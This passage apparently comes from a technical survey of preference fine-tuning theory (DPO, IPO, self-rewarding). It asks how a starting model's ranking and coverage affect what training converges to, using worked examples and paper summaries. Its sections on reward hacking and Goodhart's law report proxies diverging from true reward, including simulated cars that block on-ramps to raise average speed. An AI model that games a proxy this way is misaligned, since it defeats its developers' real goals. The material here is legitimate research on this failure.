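The starting model affects both the vectors $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ in the DPO gradient and how a change to one answer's probability spreads to others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, and so did a similar answer. When they trained on many pairs, such side effects made many chosen answers less likely.

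Features from a well-trained start may well speed up learning, but they do not determine what the model learns. To test this, Im and Li took a base model and a model already trained with DPO on the correct preference labels, then trained both on reversed labels. The DPO-trained model learned the wrong preferences faster, which Im and Li attribute to its features separating the two kinds of statement more clearly. In a similar experiment on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the first 100 steps on reversed labels undid most of what the earlier training had achieved.

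## Cases where a positive correlation does not lead to the target

Premise 4 of the informal argument requires the correlation to last. Suppose the earlier premises hold and the training signal correlates positively with true quality over the starting model's answers. By the smoothness lemma, a small training step then improves true quality. But the correlation depends on the mix of answers over which it is measured, and training changes that mix, so the correlation may not last.

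### Five answers and one bad error

Take a new prompt with five answers, a to e, which the starting model gives with equal probability.

| Answer | True value | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 3.1 |

The scores order a, b, c and d perfectly but put e, the worst answer, at the top. They order six of the ten pairs correctly and four incorrectly, so tau is 0.2. The covariance between score and value is 0.36, and the correlation is 0.21.

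Weighting each answer by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score, gives the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective with the scores as rewards and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of a | Probability of e | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 32% | 2.09 |
| 1 | 38% | 42% | 2.04 |
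| 3 | 42% | 56% | 1.73 |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 0.48 |
| limit | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The mean rises a little, peaks near $\lambda = 0.5$, and then falls all the way to the worst possible value. Write $u$ for true value. Differentiating the weighted mean gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(u, s)$$

where the subscript means that the covariance is taken under the reweighted model, not the starting one. At $\lambda = 0$ it is 0.36, which is the initial slope. As a and e crowd out the others, the covariance shrinks and turns negative.

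The endpoint depends only on which answer has the top score, even if its lead is tiny. Under Bradley-Terry, a lead of 0.1 means that judges prefer e to a only 52.5% of the time. If e had scored 2.9 instead of 3.1, tau would have been 0.4 and the limit would have been 4 instead of 0.

A negative starting correlation can also lead to the target, so the sign of the correlation does not determine the endpoint. If the true values stay the same but a to e have scores of 3.1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, tau is −0.2 and the covariance is −0.36. The mean true value first falls to 1.91, then rises to 4, the maximum.

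The same table applies to a model that trains on its own confidence. Suppose the starting model has the probabilities in the row for $\lambda = 1$. Its log-probabilities then equal the scores plus a constant, so its ranking has a tau of 0.2. If developers use these log-probabilities as the reward, with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum is the row for $\lambda = 3$, and the mean falls from 2.04 to 1.73. Even the first step lowers the mean, although tau is positive. Tau counts every pair equally, while the covariance weights answers by how often the model gives them, and this model gives e most often.

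### A correlation measured at the start

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a training reward an $r$-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a chosen base policy produces. For a model that gives one answer per prompt, the correlation is measured over answers sampled from the starting model. They define reward hacking as occurring when a model optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

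Let $G$ be the gain in true reward and $\tilde G$ the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the starting model. Their main theorem says

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the starting model, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the trained model can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

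In the five-answer example, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.015 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and the actual gain is 0.086. At $\lambda = 1$ the bound is −0.18, so it no longer rules out a loss, although the model is still slightly better than at the start.

A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$. For a given $\chi^2$, the largest gain the theorem can guarantee is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, which grows with $r$ and is close to $r/2$ when $r$ is small. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every $r$ between 0 and 1 there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. A high correlation therefore does not guarantee progress, even if the developer watches the penalty carefully.

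They tested the definition in five environments, including a traffic simulator, an insulin controller and a language model. In all five, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward at the start, but optimising it without a penalty made the true reward worse. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the highway stayed clear. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The SFT model's true reward was 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It rose to 16.81 with the best-tuned KL penalty and to 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

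This is strong evidence that a positive correlation at the start is not enough to reach the target. It gives little information about how often the problem occurs, because the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments came from earlier work on reward hacking.

### Hitting the walls

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) report how often this happens and explain it geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward has a constant slope across it. For a single prompt, each corner of the solid is an answer, and each point is a probability distribution over the answers.

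Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. If it starts inside the solid, and the angle between the proxy slope and the true slope is less than 90 degrees, true reward must rise until the path hits a wall. After that, training can only move along the wall in whatever direction still raises proxy reward, which may lower true reward.

The five-answer example, where the angle is 78 degrees, shows how this happens. Starting from equal probabilities, d, the answer with the lowest score, is the first to reach probability zero. The mean true value is then 2.20. Next c reaches zero, with the mean at 2.16, and then b, with the mean at 1.90. Only a and e remain, and probability moves from a to e. The positive correlation depended on d, which has both a low score and a low value. With equal weight on the other four answers, the covariance is negative.

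One round of success conditioning would also reach the first wall if it kept each answer at a rate proportional to its score. Russo's identity guarantees that this round helps, because the covariance is positive. But repeating the round with the same scores gives means of 2.12, 2.04 and 1.96. Each guarantee covers only one round and depends on the covariance at the start of that round.

Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments such as grids and trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy at increasing strength. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments, and this decline was rarer when the angle between the two rewards was small. The percentage does not apply to language models, whose reward errors are not randomly generated in this way.

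They also give a rule for stopping early. It needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards and halts training when the slope, the proxy gain per unit of distance, falls below a threshold set by that limit. In the five-answer example, with the limit set to the correct angle, the threshold is 98% of the initial slope. The slope drops to 64% of its initial value at the first wall, so training stops there, at the best point on the path. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could start to fall.

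### More comparisons, later turning point

The scores in these examples have fixed errors. With an external signal, developers can remove some of the errors by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Earlier experiments found that true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levels off or falls.

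In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $M$ comparisons, a KL budget $K$, and a probability $p$ that any given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. No method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

and some choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this. Both terms have a simple reading. Picking the best of $N$ answers costs a KL divergence of about $\log N$, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Meanwhile, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside them.

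The KL budget should therefore grow logarithmically with the number of comparisons $M$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues assume for convenience that their starting model chooses answers without regard to quality, so it has no head start. External comparisons still bring it to within a constant factor of the ceiling.

To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They used these smaller models to select or reweight answers sampled from a fixed language model, not to train one. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain fits a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A line in $\log M$ fits almost as well, at 0.990, while lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fit much worse. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore good,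 but the exact form is less certain. The fits are for the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The theory predicts a ceiling rather than a decline because it assumes the best possible use of the data. For a decline like the one in the five-answer example, the proxy has to score an answer wrongly, not just lack information about it.

### Probability that moves to a third answer

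Preference training can also put a pair in the right order while the better answer becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three answers and one comparison, which prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
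| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Once the probability of $y_2$ has fallen to zero, the loss is zero no matter how the remaining probability is split between $y_1$ and $y_3$. Ranking accuracy on this pair is 100% before and after training, even though the chosen answer, $y_1$, has lost a third of its probability to $y_3$, which nobody judged.

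The table shows an outcome that the loss permits but training need not produce. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so $y_1$ would become more likely relative to both. Displacement requires shared parameters. Suppose the model scores answers through one feature, brevity, and that $y_2$, $y_1$ and $y_3$ have 0, 1 and 2 units of it. Training on the preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ increases the weight on brevity, which raises the score of $y_3$ most. If the weight rises by 1, the probability of $y_1$ falls from 0.3 to about 0.17 and that of $y_2$ from 0.2 to about 0.04, while that of $y_3$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.78.

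Whether displacement is harmful depends on the unlabelled answer, $y_3$. Yin and colleagues argue that displacement does harm when the chosen answer is already as good as possible, as with code that passes every test. When the task is to write faster code, $y_3$ may be better than any answer in the data.

They then trained three small code models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and tracked the probabilities of 500 sets of answers. SFT steadily raised the probability of the chosen answers. DPO lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers, with the rejected ones falling most, and chosen answers lost probability even when DPO followed SFT. In their account, the lost probability moves to the output that the model was most confident in before the update. If so, that output gains probability whether it is good or bad. The starting model would then direct the later updates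 through its most confident output rather than through its ranking of the labelled pair, which the informal argument relies on.

### Good answers that the model almost never gives

A ranking can also be perfect over answers that the model almost never produces. If the four best answers to a prompt have probabilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a million, from best to worst, tau over those four is 1, but a developer sampling from the model would see one of them only about once in 100,000 samples.

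Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe two obstacles that result from such poor coverage. They call the first a sampling trap, in which judges cannot correct answers they rarely see, as with the Moon answers b and c.

The other obstacle, called a learning trap, remains even if someone adds the good answer to the data by hand. Since the KL-penalised optimum only reweights the starting probabilities, the good answer needs a reward advantage of $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, to match the probability of a mediocre answer that starts out 1,000 times as likely.

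One claim about DPO is that the gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen answer a tiny probability. This cannot be true at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(g_l - g_w) = 0.5$. The weight shrinks later, as the trained model approaches equal odds between the two answers. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the weight at equal odds is 0.001 with $\beta = 1$ but 0.33 with $\beta = 0.1$, so the size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$.

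Cha and Cho tested coverage with mixtures of Gaussians, where each cluster of points stands for a kind of behaviour. The true distribution had eight clusters, and training was meant to steer the model to one of them. They compared a six-cluster starting model with compressed versions that had four or three. All gave broadly similar rewards at the start, but the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster one. Over 20 runs per setting, preference training from the wider model, followed by compression, reached higher rewards with less variation than preference training from a compressed model, and extra training did not make up for the narrower start.

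An experiment with SmolLM2 language models gave similar results but is weaker evidence about coverage. The wider starting model had 360 million parameters and the narrower one 135 million, so they differed in size as well as coverage. The target was also a compressed copy of the wider model, which gave that model an advantage.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result as Kim and colleagues, that a DPO gradient step does not change the probability of answers that never appear in the comparisons. The proof keeps only first-order changes and treats answers as independent of one another, so it does not rule out displacement. It does establish that the loss contains no term that promotes a missing answer because it is good. In the paper's experiments, improving the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality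 of the rejected ones made little difference. This fits the view that good answers have to be in the data before DPO can make much use of them.

### Errors that do no harm

It would be wrong to conclude that any serious error in the training signal ruins the result. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors are harmless and others even help. Their theory covers policy gradient methods, which sample answers and raise the average reward directly, and not DPO. In the simplest version, where each answer has its own score, that score changes at the rate

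$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where $V$ is the model's current average reward. An answer that the model rarely gives has a small $\pi(y)$, so an error in its reward hardly affects training.

In the five-answer example, the error is harmless for any realistic amount of optimisation if e starts out rare. Suppose e has a probability of one in a million and a, b, c and d share the rest equally. The scores and their tau of 0.2 are unchanged, but the mean true value now reaches 3.95 at $\lambda = 3$ and is almost exactly 4 at $\lambda = 20$. The mean still tends to zero as $\lambda$ grows, but e does not become as probable as a until $\lambda$ is about 124.

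Shang and colleagues prove a similar result for policy gradient, provided the probability of the wrongly scored answers is small enough. The maximum allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so rarity protects against scoring errors only for a limited time. Rarity also holds back good answers, because a correct high reward on a rare answer has just as little effect.

Errors in the training signal can speed up training when the model gives a mediocre answer much more often than the best one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre answer's score then rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, because the model gives it more often. The model can end up giving the mediocre answer almost every time,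 and take very long to move away from it. If the training signal wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, its score falls slightly from the start and the best answer pulls ahead. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough. The faulty signal ranks answers less well than the true reward, because it doesn't distinguish mediocre answers from bad ones, but it trains the model faster.

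The same pattern appeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only when it followed both could teach both. In some cases, however, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and checked whether the reward models with higher ranking accuracy produced larger gains in true reward. They also tested a modified accuracy that ignores errors that are harmless according to their theory. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gains better than standard accuracy did, but its Spearman correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

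## Convergence theorems and what they assume about the start

A positive inner product guarantees that one small step helps, but not where training ends. A convergence theorem gives the limit, usually a rate of approach, and a list of conditions to compare with a real model. Convergence is linear if each update shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor, and quadratic if each new error is at most a fixed multiple of the square of the old one. Starting from an error of 0.1, a tenfold reduction per update gives 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, while squaring gives 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001.

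A convergence theorem's condition on the starting model matters most to the argument about head starts. If training reaches the same limit from a good initial ranking and from its reverse, the initial ranking cannot determine that limit.

### DPO with exact gradients

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies DPO in its simplest form, with a finite set of answers that each have their own adjustable score. The labels come from an external source and follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and 1. Training starts at the reference model and uses the exact gradient, which is what infinitely many labelled pairs would give.

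For a pair of answers, let $\delta_T$ be the true reward gap minus the implicit reward gap after $T$ updates. Implicit rewards start at zero, so $\delta_0$ is the true reward gap, however the reference model ranks the pair. If training draws pairs uniformly from all answers, then for every pair

$$|\delta_T| \le 0.588^{\,T}$$

The main step of the proof compares the logistic curve $\sigma$ with a straight line of slope 1/4, the curve's steepest slope. If $\sigma$ were that line, a single update at the step size Shi and colleagues choose would remove the whole error. The curve is flatter away from its steepest point, so part of the error remains, and a lower bound on the curve's slope limits how much.

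With only two answers and a true reward gap of $r$, the update is

$$\delta_{T+1} = \delta_T - 4\,\big[\sigma(r) - \sigma(r - \delta_T)\big]$$

The starting probabilities do not appear in it. The online sampler proposed by Shi and colleagues mixes uniform pairs with pairs that set a high implicit reward against a low one. In the two-answer case, this replaces the factor 4 by one over the slope of $\sigma$ at the current implicit reward gap, which is Newton's method for solving an equation. The linear part of the error then cancels, and the bound becomes $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$, which is quadratic convergence. For $r = 1$ the errors are:

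| Updates | Uniform sampling | Online sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0000004 |

Training converges to the closed-form optimum, so it can converge quickly to a wrong ranking. For the Moon pair bc with $\beta = 5$, it converges quickly to a model that still ranks c above b.

The setting is also far from practice, since nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts. When the gradient is unbiased and its noise is small enough, Shi and colleagues prove that a version of the online sampler reaches an error of at most 14 times the noise level. They have no matching guarantee for uniform sampling.

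### Finite data and coverage

With a finite number of comparisons, the starting model matters because it supplies the answers being compared. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures how well it does this. The paper's models score answers by a weighted sum of features, and the target is again the closed-form optimum, whose weights lie within a distance $R$ of the starting model's. Let $C(r)$ be the largest factor by which the target's variance in any feature direction can exceed that of a model within distance $r$ of the target. When $C(r)$ is large, samples from the model rarely show differences that matter under the target. In the worst case, $C(r)$ grows like $e^{2r}$.

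To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the weights, any method that learns only from the starting model's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$. On-policy DPO, which samples and labels new pairs from the current model each round, reaches the same error in about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch on the order of $C(R)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. These rates hold when the KL penalty is about $1/R$.

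Up to constants and logarithms, the proof shows that $r_{k+1}^2$ is at most $C(r_k)/N$, where $r_k$ is the distance to the target after round $k$ and $N$ is the batch size. With $R = 3$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and $N = 100$, the bound on the distance falls from 3 to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12, and levels off near 0.11. Learning from the starting model alone would need a batch of about 32,000 to guarantee the same distance. With $N = 40$, the bound rises to 3.18 after the first round, so the proof guarantees no improvement.

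This is a rigorous version of premise 4, because each round restores the condition that the next one requires. But that condition is coverage, not ranking, so a model within distance $R$ of the target can satisfy it while ordering most pairs wrongly. Kim, Yun and colleagues also show that the starting model's poor coverage can in principle be avoided. If half of each batch comes from a distribution computed in advance to spread comparisons over all feature directions, two rounds suffice and $C(R)$ drops out of the bound. They assume an exact judge throughout, and note that with any other judge the model converges to that judge's preferences.

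In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) consider judges whose preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. They treat DPO as a label-prediction problem and separate three sources of error: too small a model, too little data, and preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. They measure the last by adding up the log-odds of preference around a cycle of three answers, a sum that is always zero under Bradley-Terry.

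The log-odds around a triangle of responses can have a nonzero sum even when the preferences follow a consistent order. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.41, 0.85 and −0.41, which add up to 0.85. The average square of this sum over random triples, $\mathcal{I}$, limits how well any DPO model can do. With enough capacity and data, the DPO loss exceeds the lowest loss of any predictor by at most about $\mathcal{I}/24$. If all the probabilities involved stay away from 0 and 1, this excess is also at least a constant times $\mathcal{I}$.

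An excess loss of $e$ lowers accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2e}$. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two probabilities in terms of their KL divergence. In the example, with the three answers sampled equally often, the bound guarantees accuracy within 12 percentage points of the best possible. The bound is loose here, since the best Bradley-Terry fit orders all three answers correctly.

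The theorem concerns reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy, so it assumes only that the starting model gives each answer a positive probability. It does not guarantee that the final model ranks the preferred answer higher, as Wills and colleagues themselves point out.

### Strong and weak starts

The starting model affects training time much more when its own samples set the size of each update. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that samples answers, weights them by an external reward, and takes $S$ gradient steps toward the weighted distribution before sampling again. The method is ordinary policy gradient when $S = 1$, and each stage approaches the perfect imitation that Russo analysed when $S$ is very large.

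The setting has $K$ answers, each with its own score and a positive average reward. One answer is best, and samples are unlimited. If every answer starts with nonzero probability and the step size is small enough, the model converges to the best answer for every $S$. The gap between the model's average reward and the best reward eventually shrinks like $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps. The proof first shows that the model's average reward never falls from one stage to the next, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were below the best reward, the best answer's score would keep growing until the average reward passed the limit, which is a contradiction.

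Wang and colleagues illustrate a weak start with three answers that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89 and starting probabilities of 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.8995. The starting order is the reverse of the target, with a tau of −1, but training still converges to the best answer.

Convergence may take extremely long, though. Let $x$ be the starting probability of the best answer. As $x$ shrinks, policy gradient needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps, while choosing a suitable $S$ of about $1/x$ reduces this to at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For ten answers and $x = 0.01$, these expressions are $10^{18}$ and about 460, before constant factors. Under policy gradient, a common second-best answer becomes dominant first and makes the best one even rarer, as the common mediocre answer did in the earlier example. A long stage fits the reward-weighted distribution closely, which multiplies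 the odds of the best answer over any other by the ratio of their rewards, however rare the best answer is. In the three-answer example, 65 perfectly fitted stages would make the best answer the most likely.

A good starting ranking speeds up convergence here, but only the top answer matters. If the best answer starts at least as likely as every other, and the step size meets a slightly stricter condition, it stays so at every step. Its probability then never falls below $1/K$, which rules out the long delay. This is probably the best theoretical support for a head start with external rewards, though it concerns only speed. With five answers, a model that ranks the best one first and the other four in reverse order meets the starting condition with a tau of −0.2. A model that swaps only the top two does not, although its tau is 0.8.

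### Repeated rounds with a moving reference

In all these results the reward or the reference stays fixed. Developers who train in rounds often replace the reference with the latest model, which changes the limit. If DPO with $\beta = 5$ starts each round from the last round's optimum, each round multiplies the ratio of b to c by $3^{1/5}$, or about 1.25. The ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.78, 0.97 and 1.20, so b becomes more likely than c in the fourth round. Correct external labels therefore reverse the starting order, but the ratio keeps growing until the model gives almost all its probability to the best answer. Kim, Yun and colleagues regard this kind of collapse as a flaw, because the model no longer reflects how often people prefer each answer.

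Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when such rounds converge. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley-Terry. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the sampling distribution. Convergence depends on three settings: the weight $\alpha$ of the current model in the reference mixture, where a fixed model has weight $1-\alpha$; the share $s$ of the sampling that comes from the current model; and the strength of optimisation, $\lambda = 1/\beta$ as before.

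If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each winner wins with probability $1/2 + m$, the model oscillates without settling whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2 s^2}{3} > 1$$

This holds for any start near the even mixture, other than that mixture itself. For preferences of any kind, the model converges to one limit from every start if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda s}{2}\,\|A\| < 1$$

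where $A$ holds the pairwise win probabilities minus one half, and $\|A\|$ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The proof shows that one round then brings any two models closer together, so all starting points end up in the same place. With $m = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and fully on-policy sampling, convergence is certain for $\lambda$ below 1.9 and oscillation sets in above 5. In between, models that start close enough to the even mixture still settle. The penalties of 0.01 to 0.1 that Kim, Yun and colleagues call typical correspond to $\lambda$ between 10 and 100, although those figures are for other methods.

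Preferences without cycles lead to concentration instead. Suppose preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that an answer beats one further down the order at least as often as it beats one in between. If the reference always equals the current model ($\alpha = 1$), all probability goes to the top answer, from any start that gives every answer some probability. The log-odds of the top answer over each rival rise every round, so any finite disadvantage eventually disappears. For $\alpha$ below 1, the top answer's probability eventually stays above

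$$1 - \frac{1}{e^{\lambda s g/(2(1-\alpha))} - 1}$$

where $g$ reflects how far apart neighbouring answers are in win rate. With $\lambda = 10$, $s = 0.5$ and $g = 0.05$, moving $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.95 raises this guaranteed share from 60% to 91%. A lower $\alpha$, weaker optimisation or less on-policy sampling reduces the concentration.

Without strong transitivity, the starting model can affect even the final order of the answers, although the labels are external. Suppose answer 1 beats both others 51% of the time and answer 2 beats answer 3 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, answer 2 has an average win rate of 66% and answer 1 only 51%, so IPO moves answer 2 ahead. If the model almost never produces answer 3, answer 1 has the higher win rate. The starting model affects the outcome by determining which answers are compared, not through its own ranking of them.

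Chen, He and colleagues simulated these dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, with 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Oscillation and concentration both grew with $\alpha$ and $\lambda s$, as predicted. But the simulation updated four probabilities per prompt and did not train a language model. Some of the cycles may come from the set-up, which randomly picked a quality, such as helpfulness, for each pair.

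### When the model supplies the signal

When a model produces its own training labels, the starting model can determine what training converges to. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies training in which the model samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. If the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, the model converges geometrically to always giving the initial majority answer.

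This can still improve accuracy. Suppose single samples are correct 50% of the time, but the majority answer is correct on 70% of questions. Training then moves accuracy toward 70% and stops there. On the other 30% of questions, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer. A positive average correlation does not prevent this, because the model's answer to each question converges to the initial majority answer for that question.

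Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the influence of the start fades exponentially. In their scheme the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, which is also the reference for the next round. They describe the starting model by its condition number

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

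where $y^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer to prompt $x$. A confident model has a $\kappa_0$ near 1. Long answers make it very large: if the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9, $\kappa_0$ is at least 38,000 for answers of 100 tokens.

A round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half. Fu and colleagues prove that for any single-round method there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least of order

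$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training can choose from. When $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, one round cannot reliably make the model confident. In that case the samples seldom contain the most likely answer.

For $T$ rounds, they bound the chance that the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1-d$ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

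$$\frac{1}{\gamma d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two answers. The proof bounds each round's failure rate in terms of the previous condition number, and shows that the condition number contracts toward a fixed value. The term with $\kappa_0$ becomes negligible after about $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$ rounds, which is the basis for the claim that a poor start matters only for logarithmically many rounds.

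The claim is weaker than it looks because $c$ also covers the starting round. Every prompt's top answer begins with a probability of at least $c$, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$ and $\log(c\kappa_0)$ is never positive. Even after one round, the term that shrinks with further rounds is no larger than the constant term. Further rounds therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two, which does little to explain how iteration could overcome a poor start.

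More importantly for a ranking argument, true quality appears nowhere in the theorem. A perfectly fitted round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

which preserves the order of all answers. For the four Moon answers with $\beta = 1$, the condition number falls from 1.9 to 1.3 and then 1.07 over two rounds, while tau stays at 0.67. If the model had started with d, the wrong answer, in first place and a in last, the condition numbers would be identical.

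### Why one start fades and another locks in

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a result in which the starting point has a lasting effect. In each round, users choose among $K$ outputs of a model, and the next model trains on the chosen ones. The users' preferences also drift toward the kind of output they see. People still provide the labels, but their choices come to depend on the model, so the training signal is no longer external to it.

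Each output $i$ has a feature vector $\varphi_i$ of length 1, and its reward from users is the inner product of $\varphi_i$ with a preference vector $w$. Let $G$ be the smallest reward advantage that output $i$ has over any other output when $w = \varphi_i$. The theorem applies if $w$ starts within $G/4$ of $\varphi_i$ and the model already gives output $i$ nearly all its probability. The total probability of all other outputs then shrinks geometrically to zero.

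The proof is by induction. While $w$ stays that close, output $i$ has a reward advantage of at least $G/2$, so selection makes it more common. The average output then resembles it more, which keeps $w$ close for the next round. This argument uses a version of premise 4 in which the output's quality plays no part. The theorem applies to any output whose features differ from all the others'.

To meet the "nearly all" condition, output $i$ must start with more than 95% of the probability when features are perpendicular, each choice has two candidates and preferences are moderately sharp ($e$ to 1 odds for a reward gap of 1). The theorem is therefore local and does not establish that a slight initial lead always wins.

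The results of Fu and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues are compatible because they concern different properties of the starting model. The condition number measures the model's confidence, while the theorem on user preferences depends on which output the model initially ranks first. If one model gives the correct answer 60% probability and another gives a wrong answer 60%, both have a condition number of 1.67, and perfectly fitted self-rewarding makes both almost certain of their answers. The two models remain about equally confident, but their difference in correctness becomes permanent.

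The assumption that reverses the conclusion is a fixed outside source. If users' preferences did not drift, selection would favour the outputs they liked from the beginning, even if another output was more common. Wei and colleagues also prove that mixing in enough fixed reference data leads every start to the same limit. Each round then brings any two models closer together, as in the work on IPO. But their bound is conservative and, at the same sharpness of preference, guarantees this only if selected model outputs make up less than 1% of the training data.

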